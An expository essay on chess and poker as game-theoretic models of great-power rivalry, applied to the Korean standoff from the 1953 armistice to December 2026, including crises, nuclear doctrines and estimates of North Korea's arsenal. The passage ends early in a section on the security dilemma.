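# Chess and Poker as Models of Great-Power Rivalry, with the Korean Standoff as a Case

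## What does it mean to compare rivalry between states to chess or poker?

Strategists have long compared rivalry between armed states to chess and poker. In the chess comparison, two governments watch each other's forces advance until one side can no longer hold its position. Poker adds hidden information: each government conceals something from the other, such as the true state of its arsenal or its willingness to fight, and raises the stakes in the hope that the other will back down. Both comparisons became common during the Cold War. They have also seemed to fit smaller confrontations, including the one on the Korean Peninsula, where an armistice stopped a war in 1953 and no peace treaty has followed.

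Either comparison can be a figure of speech or a model. As a figure of speech, it amounts to little more than advice to be clever. Anyone who uses it as a model makes specific claims about who moves when, what each side knows and what each side wants. The vocabulary for those claims comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made it a systematic subject in 1944 with their book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theory came partly from thinking about chess and poker, according to *Games with incomplete information* (1995), the Nobel lecture of the economist John Harsanyi.

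### What the players know and what they want

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every player sees every move made so far. Siegfried (2006), in *A Beautiful Math*, compares this to playing poker with all the cards face up. In a game of incomplete information, a player does not know something important about the other player. A house buyer, for instance, does not know the lowest price the seller would take.

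Theorists often make a finer distinction between "complete" and "perfect" information. In *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), information is complete when everyone knows the structure of the game and the reasoning of the players, and perfect when everyone also sees the others' decisions. By these definitions, poker is a game of complete but imperfect information, since a player knows that the opponent wants the pot but does not know the opponent's cards. Governments know less than poker players, since they may count the other side's missiles by satellite and still not know what its leaders would risk.

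Harsanyi found a way to treat the two kinds of ignorance alike. He assumed that each player is one of several "types", each with its own preferences and beliefs, according to Econlib's *John C. Harsanyi*. A government that would fight and one that would back down may look the same from outside. Harsanyi's method treats the government's type like a face-down card, so an opponent can assign odds to each possibility. Without this step, poker would be a poor model of hidden resolve, meaning how much loss or risk a side will bear before it gives way.

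Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, as when two people bet ten dollars on a coin toss. In a mixed-motive game their interests partly clash and partly coincide, as when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), illustrates the difference with a story in which Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty sit on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching him, the game is zero-sum. If both win a prize for getting off at the same station, but Holmes would win more at one station and Moriarty at another, the game is mixed-motive. Holmes should keep his plan secret in the zero-sum version, but in the mixed-motive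 version he would do well to announce it before Moriarty can announce his.

Whatever the players' motives, theorists look for an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only their own. Everyone in a country driving on the right is an equilibrium, because no driver would do better by switching to the left alone.

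### Best play in chess and in poker

Backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of a game back to its start, shows why chess has a best line of play in principle. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player who faces three matches will lose to a competent opponent, so a player who faces four should take one. The same reasoning applies to chess, though it has vastly more positions. Every final position can be labelled a win, a loss or a draw, then the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the opening. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) gives the only three possible results: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A player who had the full set of labels could publish it without giving the opponent any advantage.

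Textbooks usually credit this result to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, went back to the original paper and found that Zermelo was mostly asking how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He answered that it never takes more moves than there are positions in the game. He did not use backward induction, which seems to have entered the subject only with the 1944 book. Every version of the theorem proves that a best line of play exists but does not identify it. People cannot compute that line, and the psychologist Andrew Colman counts this limit among the main reasons game theory so rarely solves practical problems.

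Good poker instead requires unpredictable play, because opponents can learn to read a fixed strategy. They soon learn to fold against someone who bets only on strong cards and to call someone who bets on everything. A bluff is a threat that the sender would not carry out if challenged, and in poker it is a bet on a weak hand. It works only if opponents cannot tell which bets are bluffs, so a good player mixes bluffs and bets on strong hands unpredictably. In *Randomization of threats and promises*, Schelling (1959) says the purpose of random play in zero-sum games is to stop an adversary from deducing what a player is about to do.

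Poker, like chess, has a solution. Von Neumann proved in the 1920s that every two-person zero-sum game has a best strategy for each side, one that secures as much as the rules and the opponent's choices permit. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) explains that the proof also covers games with hidden cards if players may randomise. A solution to chess specifies moves, while a solution to poker specifies the odds of choosing each move, which depend on the stakes. An opponent gains nothing by learning those odds, but must not learn the result of the random choice in a particular hand.

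### Threats and credibility

States mostly try to influence each other through threats rather than play for points. Strategists distinguish two kinds of threat. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. For example, the United States promises to defend South Korea so that North Korea will not invade it. Compellence means using a threat to make an opponent do something or stop something it is already doing. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) describes a failed attempt at compellence. In 1964 the American government began a series of "pressures" to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Some officials may have had the successful coercion of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in mind.

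Credibility is how far the other side believes that a threat or promise would be carried out. Backward induction is a strict test of credibility because it starts from what the threatening state would want to do after deterrence had failed. If a government would lose more by retaliating than by giving up a distant island, an opponent who reasons backward will expect no retaliation and take the island. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Harsanyi, Nash and Reinhard Selten calls such threats "empty". Selten's contribution was to exclude any equilibrium that depends on them.

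A state can sometimes make an empty threat credible by worsening its own position. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops, which convinces the enemy that he will not retreat. Schelling adds that a threat of destruction deters only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an opponent who complies. A government that expects an attack whether or not it complies has little reason to hold back.

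### From chess cafés to "cold poker"

Leonard, in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, begins the history of game theory with chess in the cafés of early twentieth-century Central Europe. Psychologists and mathematicians there studied the game, and the world champion Emanuel Lasker hoped it might help explain economic and social life. Leonard first saw von Neumann's 1928 paper on games as isolated, but later as part of that discussion.

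By the 1950s chess had also become a symbol of Soviet power. In *Chess is another Soviet Gambit*, a *New York Times* article, the American champion Reshevsky (1954) presented the Soviet team as an arm of Kremlin policy. Two years later the American strategist Paul Nitze used chess to explain what nuclear weapons do when nobody fires them. He wrote of "atomic queens" that may never take a piece, yet whose position decides where a bishop or a pawn can safely advance, in a passage quoted in Tocchet (1997), *The "Games" War Theorists Play*. The analogy works well because it depends only on both sides seeing where the queens stand.

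Von Neumann thought the comparison to chess mistaken. In *The Ascent of Man*, the scientist Jacob Bronowski recalled asking him whether the theory of games meant games like chess. africanmoose's *Real life is not like chess where all the information is visible*, a page of notes on the remark, gives von Neumann's answer: "Chess is a well-defined form of computation." He added that real life consists of bluffing and small deceptions. Chess players don't need to guess what their opponent is hiding. Von Neumann's complaint cannot have been that chess is solvable, because by his own theorem poker has a solution too.

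Morgenstern made the argument publicly in a *New York Times* article, "The Cold War Is Cold Poker", on February 5, 1961. Hard-Boiled Poker's *Chess vs. Poker in the Cold War* (2014) quotes from it at length. Morgenstern called the chess analogy "quite false" because nothing in chess is hidden, whereas hostile countries watch each other with suspicion. He thought one of the most fundamental problems of the day was how to make a threat effective and how to recognise a genuine one. He believed Americans should have been better at this than the Soviets, since poker was the American national game, but were not.

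A reader named Louis Wiznitzer replied in a letter dated February 26 that the United States had been losing precisely because it played poker, improvising from hand to hand while the Communists planned their moves. "You cannot beat chess with poker," he concluded. Less than two months later, an American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba collapsed. Hard-Boiled Poker suggests that this probably won people over to Wiznitzer's view.

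An article in the May 1962 issue of *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, developed Wiznitzer's complaint into a theory of national styles. In its terms, chess players follow a "strategy of finality", in which all the moves are connected and only checkmate counts. Poker and bridge players follow a "strategy of opportunity", in which they play a series of separate deals and try to finish ahead overall. According to the article, Americans treated Berlin, Laos and Cuba as separate hands and tried to win every one, while Soviet planners could give up a position, as a chess player sacrifices a piece in a gambit, because they knew what they wanted in return. The article also credited the Soviets with handling bluffs better, since they treated a called bluff as a step to another prepared position, while for Americans it meant defeat or a dangerous escalation.

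The article's portrait of American habits is shrewd in places, but it offers little evidence for its portrait of the Soviets. It opens by mocking Americans for believing in a secret Soviet "master plan", then attributes to Moscow a single policy that governs its conduct everywhere, without citing any Soviet decision in support. In October of the same year, the Soviet government agreed to remove the nuclear missiles it had secretly sent to Cuba. Both the secrecy and the retreat fit poorly with the image of a chess master.

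Morgenstern and his critics were also not quite disagreeing, because he was writing about information and they were writing about time. A government can plan ten years ahead and still not know what its opponent would fight for. The Dutch grandmaster J. H. Donner, quoted by the Exeter Chess Club, jibed that Americans trust bluff and escalation over "scheming and patience". His remark concerns the players' temperament, not whether their contest involves hidden information.

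### Both games are zero-sum

A more serious objection to both comparisons is that in chess and poker, whatever one side wins, the other loses. Two nuclear-armed governments can both lose nearly everything, so although each wants to prevail, both want to avoid war. Schelling held that pure conflict is a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination but otherwise "not even in war". *Game Theory & the Nuclear Standoff* (1985) blames von Neumann's choice of the name "game theory" for the habit of treating such interactions as contests to be won, and asks readers to stop thinking of poker and chess.

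It was not always obvious that a conflict could be non-zero-sum at its core. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey confessed that he had not understood this until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*. He had assumed that the hostile part of a conflict could be separated from the shared part.

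*Elements of Game Theory* takes the opposite view, that most military problems fit a two-player zero-sum game. This is defensible for problems within a war, such as strategic bombing and the search for submarines, which Leonard describes as the first military uses of game theory. A submarine captain shares no interest with the crew of the aircraft hunting the submarine. The claim is much less plausible for the decision whether to go to war.

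An example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows what changes when interests overlap. Two countries dispute a piece of territory, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to mobilise its army. If both mobilise, war is likely. If neither does, they will probably divide the land peacefully. If only one does, it takes all the land without a fight. The numbers are illustrative, but the ranking of outcomes is the Academy's. Each cell gives country A's payoff first.

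| | B mobilises | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A mobilises | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A refrains | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The two countries' combined payoffs range from 0, for war, to 6, whereas in a zero-sum game every cell would have the same total. Theorists call this game Chicken. It has two equilibria in which exactly one country mobilises, and a third in which each mobilises at random. With these payoffs, each country mobilises half the time in the third equilibrium, so both mobilise a quarter of the time. If the loser's payoff rises from 1 to 2, each country's chance of mobilising falls to a third, and the chance that both do falls to a ninth. A side that wants to avoid war therefore has a reason to make defeat more bearable for its opponent, unlike a player in chess or poker.

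Recognising mixed motives does not settle policy, however. If the loser's payoff in Chicken changes from 1 to −1, giving way becomes worse than war, and each country does better by mobilising whatever the other does. The game is then the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if both had held back. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, reports that von Neumann saw the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma and concluded that the United States should attack at once. Neither side attacked, and Field infers that deterrence depends on behaviour which the usual assumption of rational, self-regarding players cannot explain. That may be too strong, since the Academy's analysis does produce deterrence from rational players, provided that a country can bind itself in advance to respond. But Field's doubt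 about that proviso is fair, because it is unclear what a purely self-interested government would gain by retaliating after a devastating first strike.

### What each comparison can still isolate

If neither game has the right payoffs, each still has one feature worth borrowing, and the mobilisation game shows what each feature does.

In a chess-like model of rivalry, states take turns and see each other's moves. Suppose that A moves first and commits itself to mobilise if, and only if, B does. B sees this before choosing. B would now get a payoff of 0 from mobilising and 3 from refraining, so neither country mobilises. The payoffs for each combination of choices are unchanged; only the order of moves and what B can see are different. A's response need not be certain. B gets 4 from mobilising if A fails to respond, so any chance of a response above one in four makes the sure 3 from refraining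 the better choice. Threats can also build up through many such visible moves, which is the idea behind an escalation ladder, an ordered list of steps from peace to nuclear war.

Poker adds hidden information to the comparison. Suppose A thinks there is a one in five chance that B would mobilise no matter what. If A promises to respond for certain, it gets a payoff of 3 if B is cautious and war, worth 0, if B is not, for an average of 2.4. If A instead promises to respond with a probability just above one in four, a cautious B still holds back, and A has a good chance of avoiding war with the other type. The average rises to about 2.55. The weaker threat is better here because A is unsure which type B is, so this result could not arise in chess, where both players see the whole board.

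Neither chess nor poker allows for newcomers. Tocchet points out that in war, unlike in most games, new players, aims and rules can appear halfway through, and commanders may not know how their own orders turned out. The Korean War began in June 1950 when North Korea invaded South Korea, and within five months American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other.

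## What has happened in the Korean standoff since 1953?

The fighting in Korea stopped on 27 July 1953, after killing more than two million people by most estimates. The American-led United Nations Command signed an armistice with the North Korean army and the Chinese force that had come to its aid. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to fight on until he had unified the country. He refused to sign, although his troops observed the terms. The armistice left a political settlement to a later conference, which met at Geneva in 1954 and broke up without agreeing on Korea.

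Both armies pulled back two kilometres from a Military Demarcation Line. The strip between them, the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), runs 248 kilometres across the peninsula. An estimated two million mines lie in and around it, according to ABC News' *S. Korea says border blasts injured 3 officers* (2026). The armistice set no such line at sea. The United Nations Command itself drew the Northern Limit Line off the west coast, which North Korea does not accept. Several of the deadliest clashes since 1953 have taken place near that line.

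### The parties and what they want

In 1953 each Korean government claimed the whole peninsula, and South Korea's constitution still does. The United States signed a defence treaty with the South that October. Strategists use the term "extended deterrence" for such a promise to defend an ally. American forces kept nuclear weapons in South Korea from 1958 to 1991. North Korea signed treaties with the Soviet Union and China in 1961 and a new one with Russia in 2024. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, calls the Russian treaty a de facto military alliance.

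North Korean officials say they want security from the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea says US-led arms buildup justifies expanding nuclear force* reports that at a conference in Beijing in September 2026, Vice Defence Minister Kim Kang Il blamed tensions on an "invariable" hostile American policy and called his country's nuclear status "the line of no retreat". North Korea also wants other governments to accept that status. Han thinks its aims have grown, and that an arsenal first built to protect the regime is now meant for coercing South Korea and fighting a war on the peninsula. It is impossible to tell from the weapons alone whether this is right, because a short-range nuclear missile that could help to stop an invasion could also support one.

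Lee Jae Myung, South Korea's president since 2025, says he rejects unification by force or "absorption". In August 2026 he called for talks on a "peace regime" to replace the armistice (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). The United States has tried for more than three decades to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. China has supported the North since 1950 and does not want a war or a collapse on its border. President Donald Trump says that China does not want Kim Jong Un, the North's leader, to have nuclear weapons, though Chinese officials now seldom say so in public.

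### Eight crises

Many infiltrations and firefights have followed the armistice. In the eight episodes below, one side made a threat or a demand and the other had to decide how seriously to take it.

| Crisis | Threat or demand | What followed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pueblo*, 1968 | The United States masses ships and aircraft to free a captured crew | North Korea holds the crew for 11 months, until an American general signs a confession | 1 American |
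| Tree-cutting killings, 1976 | The alliance returns to cut down a tree, with bombers overhead | North Korean troops watch, and their leader expresses regret | 2 Americans |
| First nuclear crisis, 1993–94 | Washington prepares sanctions; Pyongyang says sanctions mean war | North Korea freezes its reactor in return for energy aid | None |
| *Cheonan*, 2010 | Seoul demands an apology for a sunken ship; Pyongyang threatens war over any punishment | South Korea cuts trade but does not strike | 46 South Koreans |
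| Yeonpyeong, 2010 | North Korea warns against an artillery drill, then shells the island | South Korea fires back and later repeats the drill | 4 South Koreans; Northern losses unknown |
| Landmines, 2015 | North Korea gives the South 48 hours to silence its loudspeakers | The North expresses regret and the South stops broadcasting | None |
| "Fire and fury", 2017 | Trump threatens North Korea over any further threats | Missile and nuclear tests continue, then talks begin | None |
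| Drone flights, 2024 | North Korea threatens retaliation if drones return | No clash; courts later convict South Korea's president | None |

The *Pueblo* crisis began two days after 31 North Korean commandos tried to reach the South Korean president's residence and kill him. On 23 January 1968, North Korean boats surrounded the USS *Pueblo*, a lightly armed American intelligence ship, off the east coast. Their gunfire killed one sailor, and they took the other 82 men prisoner. President Lyndon Johnson sent an aircraft carrier and called up more than 14,000 reservists. But an attack would have endangered the prisoners and risked another war in Asia while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. North Korea insisted on a confession, an apology and a promise not to spy again. That December, an American general signed the document North Korea had written, after reading out a statement that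 it was false. North Korea released the crew the same day and kept the ship.

This attempt at compellence failed even though North Korea could see the American forces gathering. The South Korean president, Park Chung-hee, had wanted to retaliate for the raid on his residence, and Johnson sent an envoy to talk him out of it. In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people aboard. The United States again sent ships but did not attack.

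In August 1976, American and South Korean soldiers went to trim a poplar that blocked the view between guard posts at Panmunjom, the meeting place inside the DMZ. A North Korean officer told them to stop. When they carried on, his men attacked with axes and clubs and killed two American officers. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued for a strike on North Korean targets, but President Gerald Ford chose to have the tree cut down instead. Three days after the killings, engineers cut it down in under an hour, with infantry beside them, B-52 bombers in the air and an aircraft carrier on its way. North Korean soldiers arrived with machine guns and watched. Kim Il Sung, the North's leader and Kim Jong Un's grandfather, sent a message the same day that called the killings regrettable but accepted no blame.

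The two cases are hard to compare as tests of American resolve, because Washington asked for much less in 1976. North Korea only had to let a tree be cut down that year, whereas in 1968 it would have had to hand over valuable prisoners.

#### The first nuclear crisis

In March 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal that June, a day before it would have taken effect, but the dispute continued. In March 1994, a North Korean negotiator told the South that Seoul would become a "sea of fire" if war broke out. That May, technicians began removing fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from the North's reactor at Yongbyon.

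President Bill Clinton's administration sought United Nations sanctions and studied an air strike on Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. In June, Clinton's advisers were discussing reinforcements for South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme. In October, the United States and North Korea signed an agreement that promised North Korea two reactors less suited to making bombs, and fuel oil until they were ready.

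Nobody learned whether either threat had been a bluff, because Carter gave both governments a way to stop before they had to act. The agreement lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the North left the treaty in 2003. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests since 2006, the last and most powerful in 2017, according to The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*.

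#### Two attacks in 2010

On 26 March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* broke in two near the Northern Limit Line, and 46 sailors died. An investigation led by South Korea, with experts from four other countries, concluded in May that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it. Pyongyang denied this and threatened all-out war if anyone punished it. Seoul cut most trade with the North and announced that it would resume propaganda broadcasts across the border. When the North threatened to fire on the loudspeakers, South Korea installed them but left them off.

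In November, North Korea demanded that the South cancel an artillery drill on Yeonpyeong, an island near the same disputed line. The marines there went ahead with the drill. North Korean guns then fired about 170 shells at the island and the waters around it, killing two marines and two civilians. The marines returned fire with about 80 shells. South Korean jets were in the air but did not attack.

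Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that South Korea's first plans for retaliation included air strikes. He thought the plans disproportionate, and American officials spent days arguing for restraint. On 20 December the South repeated the drill despite a North Korean warning of a heavier attack. North Korea did nothing and said the drill was not worth a reaction. In hindsight the December warning looks like a bluff, but a similar warning in November had come before a real attack, and South Korean commanders had no reliable way to tell the two apart beforehand.

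#### Loudspeakers and "fire and fury"

On 4 August 2015 landmines in the DMZ maimed two South Korean soldiers. Seoul blamed the North, which denied responsibility. The South then turned on its border loudspeakers for the first time in 11 years. On 20 August the two armies exchanged artillery fire without casualties. Kim Jong Un declared a "quasi-state of war" and gave the South 48 hours to stop the broadcasts. South Korea kept broadcasting, but both sides sent senior officials to Panmunjom shortly before the deadline. After three days of talks, the North expressed regret that the soldiers had been hurt, without admitting it had laid the mines, and the South switched off the loudspeakers. Each government could present the deal to its public as a gain, which probably made it easier to stop.

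Two years later North Korea tested its first intercontinental ballistic missiles. On 8 August 2017 Trump warned that any more North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". Within hours the North said it was considering a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory with a large air base. Taken literally, Trump's warning had already failed to deter the North, and the punishment he promised did not come.

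A looser reading is more favorable to Trump. Kim put off the Guam plan and never carried it out. But he launched a missile over Japan the same month, tested what the North called a hydrogen bomb in September and fired a longer-range missile in November. He then declared his nuclear force complete, and in his New Year speech he offered to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. American pressure, the North's technical progress and the approach of the Games all changed during those months, so we cannot tell from the sequence alone which of them influenced him.

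#### Drones over Pyongyang

In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, threatened disaster if another drone appeared, and the North blew up sections of two roads leading to the South. South Korea's defence minister vaguely denied the flights, and the ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny them. No military clash followed, according to *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (Kim Tong-hyung, Associated Press, 2026).

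On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Prosecutors later argued that the drone flights had been part of the martial law scheme. On 12 June 2026 a Seoul court agreed and sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison for benefiting the enemy and abusing his power (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case*, 2026). Yoon's lawyers said the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had sent south earlier in 2024.

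The Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026. It interpreted the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, as requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. It judged Yoon's motive as severely as the lower court had. It found that he had approved the operation to create conditions for martial law, and it called the attempt to trigger North Korean provocations "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Yoon had already received a life sentence in February for leading an insurrection.

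These findings make it harder to describe 2024 as a contest between two states. Deterrence assumes that a government wants its opponent to hold back. If the courts are right, the South Korean president wanted North Korea to hit back, but its leaders, who could not have known this, did not.

### From summits to "two hostile states"

The diplomacy that began with the Olympics moved quickly. Kim met the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, three times in 2018, and that September their defence ministers agreed to stop military drills and flights near the border. Kim and Trump met in Singapore in June 2018, where Kim promised to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" and Trump offered security guarantees. Their joint statement did not define denuclearisation or specify who would act first. Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

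At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex in exchange for relief from the most important sanctions. Trump wanted him to give up more, and they left without an agreement. They met once more, at the inter-Korean border that June. The Korea Herald's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026) notes that the three meetings produced no lasting agreement on the nuclear programme. North Korea blew up the liaison office it shared with the South in 2020, and the 2018 military agreement broke down in 2023 and 2024.

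In December 2023 Kim abandoned the goal of unification, which both Korean governments had professed since the country was divided. He told a party meeting that the Koreas were "two states hostile to each other" and called the South "the most hostile state" (speeches quoted in Idomoto and Kang, 2025, *The Bargaining Theory of War and North Korea*). The next month he ordered officials to remove references to the "northern half" of Korea from the constitution.

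North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March 2026. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the government posted the full text that November. The constitution no longer contains the phrases "peaceful unification" and "national unity". Article 2 now states that North Korea borders the "Republic of Korea to the south", using the South's official name (translation in *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, Pyongyang Examiner, 2026).

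Edward Howell, an Oxford lecturer whom Cole interviewed, takes the change to mean that the South is now a permanent enemy. Kim's speeches support this reading. In February 2026 he said that the North had "absolutely no business dealing with South Korea", but Article 2 is milder. Cole also cites a South Korean report that the article's drafters may have wanted to treat the South as a separate state without calling it hostile or fixing a sea border. Fixing one would matter a great deal, because the *Cheonan* and Yeonpyeong attacks both took place near the disputed sea border.

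### Forces and declared doctrines

North Korea has about 1.28 million soldiers, more than twice as many as the South, but much of their equipment is decades old. Idomoto and Kang count over 3,500 tanks, mostly of designs from the 1960s or earlier. The North has 545 combat aircraft, but its pilots reportedly fly about an hour a month, compared with an average of 6.8 hours for American fighter pilots in 2021. South Korea has modern tanks and rocket artillery, and 28,500 American troops are stationed there, with more in Japan. The North's artillery partly makes up for its conventional weakness, since the centre of Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border. Idomoto and Kang argue that the North's nuclear weapons are a response to the same weakness.

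A law of September 2022 sets out when North Korea would use those weapons. It permits nuclear use if an attack with weapons of mass destruction has begun or seems imminent. The same test applies to any attack, even a conventional one, on the leadership, the nuclear command or important strategic targets. The law also allows nuclear use to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or in any crisis that threatens the state's existence. Kim alone commands the nuclear forces. If an attack endangers that command, the law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

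North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution in 2023, and the 2026 revision widened Kim's authority over the weapons. Han reads these steps as an absolute, long-term commitment to keeping the weapons. But the constitution is weak evidence of a permanent commitment, because parliament has rewritten it several times since 2012. The money and effort North Korea puts into the weapons are stronger evidence.

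South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on the American promise to defend it and on its own plan, the three-axis system. The first part, Kill Chain, would detect preparations for a North Korean missile launch and destroy the missiles on the ground. The second, air and missile defence, would try to shoot down any that were launched. The third, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, would respond to a nuclear attack by targeting the North's leaders with conventional missiles and special forces. South Korea developed Kill Chain in the early 2010s, announced the retaliation plan in 2016 and set up a strategic command in 2024 to run all three.

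The United States declared in 2022 that the Kim regime would not survive if it used nuclear weapons. In 2023, the United States and South Korea created a joint group to plan for a nuclear crisis. South Korea's Kill Chain plan and North Korea's 2022 nuclear law both provide for action against an attack that only seems imminent. This raises the danger of pre-emption, in which one side strikes first because it believes the other is about to attack.

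### How many weapons North Korea has

No outsider knows the size of North Korea's nuclear arsenal. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the country had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 90 in total. SIPRI's summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), gives equivalent figures. SIPRI's estimate of assembled warheads was 50 a year earlier and has doubled since 2023, according to Asiae's *President Lee* (2026).

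In July 2026, Han put the number of weapons at 60 to 100. South Korea's defence minister said in August that the usual figure was 80 to 120, but that it came from private researchers and he could not confirm it.

These estimates are closer than they look, because the bottom of Han's range matches SIPRI's count of assembled warheads, and SIPRI's figure for available material falls inside both of the higher ranges. Analysts base their estimates partly on how much material the North's plants could have produced, and must then guess how much went into each bomb. Han estimates that the North can now make 7 to 18 more weapons a year. At that rate it would add 35 to 90 in five years, so uncertainty about future production is almost as large as the disagreement over the present stockpile.

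The types of weapon are changing too. North Korea has unveiled a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20, which it says can reach the American mainland. It also has shorter-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and it has rehearsed nuclear strikes on South Korean airfields, ports and command posts. On a visit to weapons plants in November 2026, Kim called for tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, to be deployed "across multiple domains for different missions". He also said he would treat any attempt to deny the North's nuclear status as "an open declaration of war". Other governments routinely deny that status, so the threat is hard to take literally.

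### The situation in early December 2026

On 21 September 2026 two mines exploded in the DMZ and wounded three South Korean soldiers, two of them seriously. The soldiers had been opening a patrol route through ground rarely visited for decades. They were about ten metres south of the demarcation line, and their commander had just decided to turn back. Investigators found TNT but no metal fragments, which suggested that the mines were not South Korean or American. They also found an active North Korean mine on the southern side. The United Nations Command concluded that the armistice had been violated, as The Korea Times' *UN Command says Armistice Agreement violation occurred over DMZ mine blast* (2026) reports.

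Kim Yo Jong accused Seoul of fabricating the evidence and threatened "merciless" retaliation for any countermeasure. South Korea's military had promised "appropriate and corresponding measures" before the final report. When it formally blamed the North on 5 October, its deputy chief called for an apology and the removal of the mines, according to Jung (2026), in *Seoul concludes North Korea responsible for DMZ mine explosions*. In 2015, a similar explosion led to artillery fire within 16 days.

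The two Koreas have also begun to respond to each other's weapons tests. On 3 October the North launched a missile linked to its hypersonic programme, which develops fast, manoeuvrable weapons that are hard to intercept. A spokesman for South Korea's military called the launch a protest against the South's successful test of a hypersonic glide vehicle.

While relations between the Koreas have worsened, Trump has been trying to revive his relationship with Kim. CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim* reported in August 2026 that Trump expected a meeting that year. A few days later, the United States published an account of a call between the American and South Korean foreign ministers that did not mention denuclearisation, which it had reaffirmed as a goal in July. South Korean officials insisted that nothing had changed. But Park (2026), in *North Korea denuclearization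 missing from US readout*, reports that Ban Kil-joo, a professor at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, thinks the omission was meant to make room for talks. Kim had said in 2025 that he could talk to the Americans if they dropped their demand for denuclearisation.

Kim has meanwhile strengthened his position with China. President Xi Jinping visited North Korea in June 2026, and on 1 December he received Kim in Beijing for the first state visit by a North Korean leader since 1982 (Seiler, *Kim Jong-un's State Visit*, 2026). Xi promised "firm support" for Kim's leadership and called for better cross-border transport and more trade (Xinhua, *Xi holds talks with Kim*, 2026). The two leaders agreed to defend their countries' sovereignty and security through close communication. Neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear programme or possible talks with Washington (The Korea Times,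 *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks*, 2026). China's silence about the weapons helps Kim even if Xi still dislikes them.

On 2 December Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump was willing but "not desperate" to meet Kim. Two days later a reporter at the White House brought up the summit, and Trump replied, "We'll be meeting. Yeah," without saying whom he meant. He told Fox News the same day that he would see Kim "pretty soon", but gave no date.

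## How can threats accumulate without an endgame?

Since 1953 both sides in Korea have added weapons, exercises and warnings, but neither has resumed the war or ended it. A chess-like model of escalation produces the same kind of deadlock when its players are free to wait, even though players in ordinary chess work towards checkmate.

### Why states arm when neither wants war

A state that buys weapons to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe. They buy weapons in turn, and the first state may end up facing a larger threat than before. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. States have no higher authority to protect them, and each, in Herz's words (quoted by E-International Relations), sees "its own measures as defensive and measures of others as potentially threatening". *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains how this can lead even states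 with compatible goals into competition and war.

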